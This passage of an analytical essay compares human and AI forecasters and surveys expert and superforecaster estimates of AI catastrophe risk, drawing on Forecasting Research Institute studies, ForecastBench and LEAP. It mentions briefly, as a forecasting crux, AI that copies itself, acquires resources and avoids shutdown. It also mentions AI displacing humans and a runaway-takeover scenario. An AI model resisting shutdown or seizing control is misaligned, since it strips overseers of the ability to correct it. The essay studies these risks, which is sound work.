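Good evidence supported his view at the time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between its best human forecasters and AI bots, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. In the second quarter of 2025, just before the interview, the bots scored −20.03, their worst result in any published round. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, the latter statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

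The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasts of real events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an FRI update published soon after the second interview, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so at that rate the gap of 0.020 would close in a little over a year. FRI projected that the models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, FRI presented this as evidence on the disagreement between Silver and Cowen. One reader objected that the comparison was unfair to the AI because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

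The superforecasters expected to lose their lead to AI sooner than Silver expected them to. In an FRI survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat the superforecaster benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the survey.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters, though probably not better. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He has an interest in the matter because he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, but when he wrote, AI systems held five of the top ten places in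 that summer's Metaculus Cup.

Good Judgment Inc., which sells human forecasts and so has the opposite interest, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters who had answered a single round of questions in 2024. FRI had to estimate how those forecasters would have done on later questions, and the estimate gets less reliable every month. This is a serious criticism of ForecastBench, and FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots answered the same questions at the same time and did almost equally well.

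Silver was wrong by a wide margin, at least about the kind of question used in these contests. He expected AI to need until about 2040, but it took only two years. Cowen was almost exactly right. Silver may still be right about election forecasting, since a good average over hundreds of varied questions doesn't prove that an AI can build a better election model than he can.

Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. That matters for AIRO's forecasts for 2050, which have the same weakness as the superforecasters' forecasts for 2100.

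### From doubt to alarm

Silver's doubts about AI forecasters were part of a wider doubt about how far AI would advance. In the 2024 interview, he said that in the six months since his book went to the printer, he had become a little less convinced that superintelligence was inevitable. He thought it plausible that AI would level off at the ability of a very smart human generalist. He also wondered whether language models had revealed more about the mathematical structure of language than about machine intelligence. A year later, he thought AI did reason and sometimes found it quite smart, but he saw a big gap between an AI that could do most desk jobs and a superintelligence. These doubts are reasons to lower the chance of a level 10 on his scale.

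Between the two interviews, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it far surpasses humans, possibly with fatal results. Silver had read an early draft and given feedback. He discussed what he saw as the report's central flaw on the podcast he presents with Maria Konnikova, according to the show's producer, Pushkin. He was still sceptical of this kind of runaway progress that July, telling Cowen he didn't think he had ever been convinced that there would be an intelligence explosion.

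By 2026 he sounded much more worried. He titled one of his newsletters that year *The singularity won't be gentle*, contradicting the title of *The Gentle Singularity*, an optimistic essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman. On 24 November 2026 he published another, *AI is moving way too fast*. In a note that day quoting from it, Silver (2026) called the situation "increasingly unhinged". It seemed insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were racing to build AI that improves itself into a superintelligence without a confident plan for controlling it.

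This is a change from 2025, because he was now treating as an urgent danger something he had recently doubted would happen. But it is consistent with *On the Edge*, where he wrote that he would not halt AI's progress "permanently and irrevocably" even if he could, because civilisation has to learn to live with the technology it builds. Someone can reject a permanent ban and still think that companies are moving recklessly fast.

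The change makes his stated p(doom) harder to use. If all the risk comes from level 10, and level 10 is as likely to go well as badly, his range of 2–20% implies a 4–40% chance that AI reaches that level. A range that wide could fit both the doubts of 2025 and the alarm of November 2026. The 2–20% estimate also dates from September 2024, so it is not good evidence of what he thinks now.

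## What later studies show about the gap

The superforecasters may have given low odds of an AI disaster simply because they expected powerful AI to arrive late. After the tournament, FRI surveyed the participants again and asked them to assume powerful AI would arrive by 2070. If timing explained the whole gap, the two groups should have given similar answers.

### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

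FRI worded the assumption in two ways. In one version, the world gets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour altogether or that changes the world just as profoundly. In the other, it gets transformative AI, which FRI defined only by its result, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Hadshar gives the medians:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
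|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts who answered this survey.

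When they assumed that AGI would arrive, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast, but the experts raised theirs too. The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' without any assumption, six times if AGI arrives and three times if transformative AI does. In percentage points, however, the gap widens from just under two to five if AGI arrives. So the groups' different expectations about timing explain some of their disagreement, but probably less than half of it.

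Even the quadrupling may be partly due to the question's wording. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction and did not say that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the superforecasters had put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%, the same figures they gave when assuming AGI. The comparison is rough, because the tournament's 6% came from experts in every field. But if people took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have changed their estimates.

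### A second debate, about AI alone

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with a smaller group and a procedure called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on this. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because FRI picked people from opposite ends of the debate, the size of the gap between them is much less informative than how far they moved and why.

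The format fixed most of what participants had disliked about the tournament. FRI paid people by the hour and gave them one main question. Every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant, usually with a moderator, and each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

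The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

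By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did. This counts against Scott Alexander's suggestion that the superforecasters had never had time to absorb the case for worrying. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but 80 hours is a reasonable amount of time to consider one. The disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

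### What would change their minds

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might shift people's estimates of the risk, and collected forecasts on about three dozen, almost all of which would resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and then how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. A good crux had to be reasonably likely as well as important, since an event that would greatly raise everyone's estimates but almost certainly won't happen would do little to settle the disagreement.

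The question that did most to narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report illustrates this with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If testers didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average the answer would bring them about one percentage point closer, or 5% of their disagreement.

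That is a small effect for the best question that 22 people could find in two months. The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening.

Both groups cared a lot about what their own side would come to think. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their views. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely didn't trust each other's analysis. Giving more weight to their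 own side could be tribal loyalty, but it could also be sensible, because when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something.

### The next thousand years

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

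FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one of these at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, with a median of 35%. The sceptics gave 7.6% for the years before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. (These don't add up to 30% because each is a separate median.)

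The sceptics expected a long delay partly because they thought the last few per cent of human tasks might take decades to automate, as they have for self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. They still took the risk seriously, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

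The groups' disagreement rested on different base rates. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both are historically accurate, and no question that resolves by 2030 will show which one applies to AI.

The definitions may also make the disagreement look larger than it is. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise mostly agreed with the concerned group, thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome. Someone with this view can be very worried about AI and still give a fairly low probability of extinction.

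### Who was right about the short run

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and FRI scored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
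| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may expect more of new technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on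 climate technology.

The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The average individual in either group, like Tetlock's political experts, did no better than crude rules that assume no change or extend the current trend.

Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks, so FRI could not use it to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy score combines questions about hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, which makes it a poor measure of who understands AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

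The superforecasters' record on AI has not improved much since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

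Todd is one writer grading a selection of forecasts, including his own, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But his own forecasts were also too low. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and it did so in September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 also expected this to happen much later, with a median date of about 2054.

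Some of the most alarmed forecasters instead overestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable predictions in their own scenario and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the speed they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their error was much smaller than that of a forecast of 2054 for something that happened in 2026.

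### Newer estimates of the risk

*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel through which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The old gap between experts and superforecasters on the speed and importance of AI has almost gone. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, although FRI defined it differently then.

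Forecasts on Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which FRI borrowed for the panel, also rose. Over nine months, superforecasters' average forecast of the level AI would reach by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about catastrophe. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' conditional forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The table compares these forecasts with the tournament's medians and the first results of AIRO, FRI's automated forecasts, from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

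| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Every row uses the same threshold for a catastrophe, and none gives a figure for extinction, but the definitions of AI's responsibility differ. LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes, and AIRO about those in which AI is the proximate cause. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a war fought with AI weapons counts as a catastrophe caused by AI.

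The LEAP experts gave 5% by 2100, less than half the figure from the tournament's AI experts. The two groups are mostly different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried. LEAP draws on leading AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, and their lower figure suggests that the tournament's recruitment did raise the expert median.

FRI's summary gives both groups' medians only for a smaller disaster, one killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters were more pessimistic, putting the chance of AI causing such an event by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. So superforecasters now expect AI to be powerful and to do serious harm. But the summary doesn't show whether they also give higher odds of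 a true catastrophe than they did in 2022, which matters most here.

AIRO's forecast for 2100 is almost identical to that of the tournament's AI experts. It is the median of forecasts from four leading AI models, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The dashboard changes with the models and the news, which may be why Harford quoted a figure below 5% for 2050. The models learned about AI risk from the same books, blogs and surveys as everyone else, so their agreement with the experts is not much of an independent check.

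### From errors about speed to errors about danger

Superforecasters clearly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their own answers give the strongest reason to think this made them too relaxed about its dangers. They raised their extinction forecast when asked to assume AGI by 2070, and the LEAP experts put the risk for 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 study put most of the danger after 2100 because they expected AI to take centuries to displace humans. If it takes decades, much of that danger presumably moves into this century. The main reason to trust superforecasters is their record, and on AI that record is worse than the experts'.

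The best reply is that the sceptics' case never depended on AI being bad at mathematics. In the 2023 study, they gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. The sceptics also said in advance that this would barely affect their median estimate of the risk, which would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group would have become less worried, putting the risk at 20% instead of about 24%. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, but by the participants' own estimates, this should hardly change the debate.

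Participants disagreed even about whether explosive economic growth would be bad news. Ten of the 22 said growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable machines, while others saw it as a sign that the machines had become dangerous.

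Events have also partly borne out the superforecasters' expectations about AI's economic effects and regulation. Most forecasters thought that AI's effects on GDP and employment would still be small by now, and Todd agrees that they are. The superforecasters had also expected regulation, and in June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models. This fits the sceptics' view better than a scenario in which nobody tries to intervene, though one directive doesn't prove that governments will react in time.

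Superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which justifies raising their risk estimate. Their conditional forecast suggests that even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise it only from 0.225% to 1%. The experts also underestimated AI, and the same correction raises their estimate from 2% to 6%.

The sceptics doubted rapid extinction partly because they assumed the world usually changes slowly, and the same assumption may have led superforecasters to underestimate AI. If it misled them about benchmarks and revenue, it could also have misled them about how quickly a disaster might unfold, which is a reason to put the risk somewhat higher than 1%. A forecast conditional on AGI would not correct for that error about speed. But nobody has measured how large the error is, and the scored questions don't show that it is large enough to raise the superforecasters' estimate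 to the experts' 6%.
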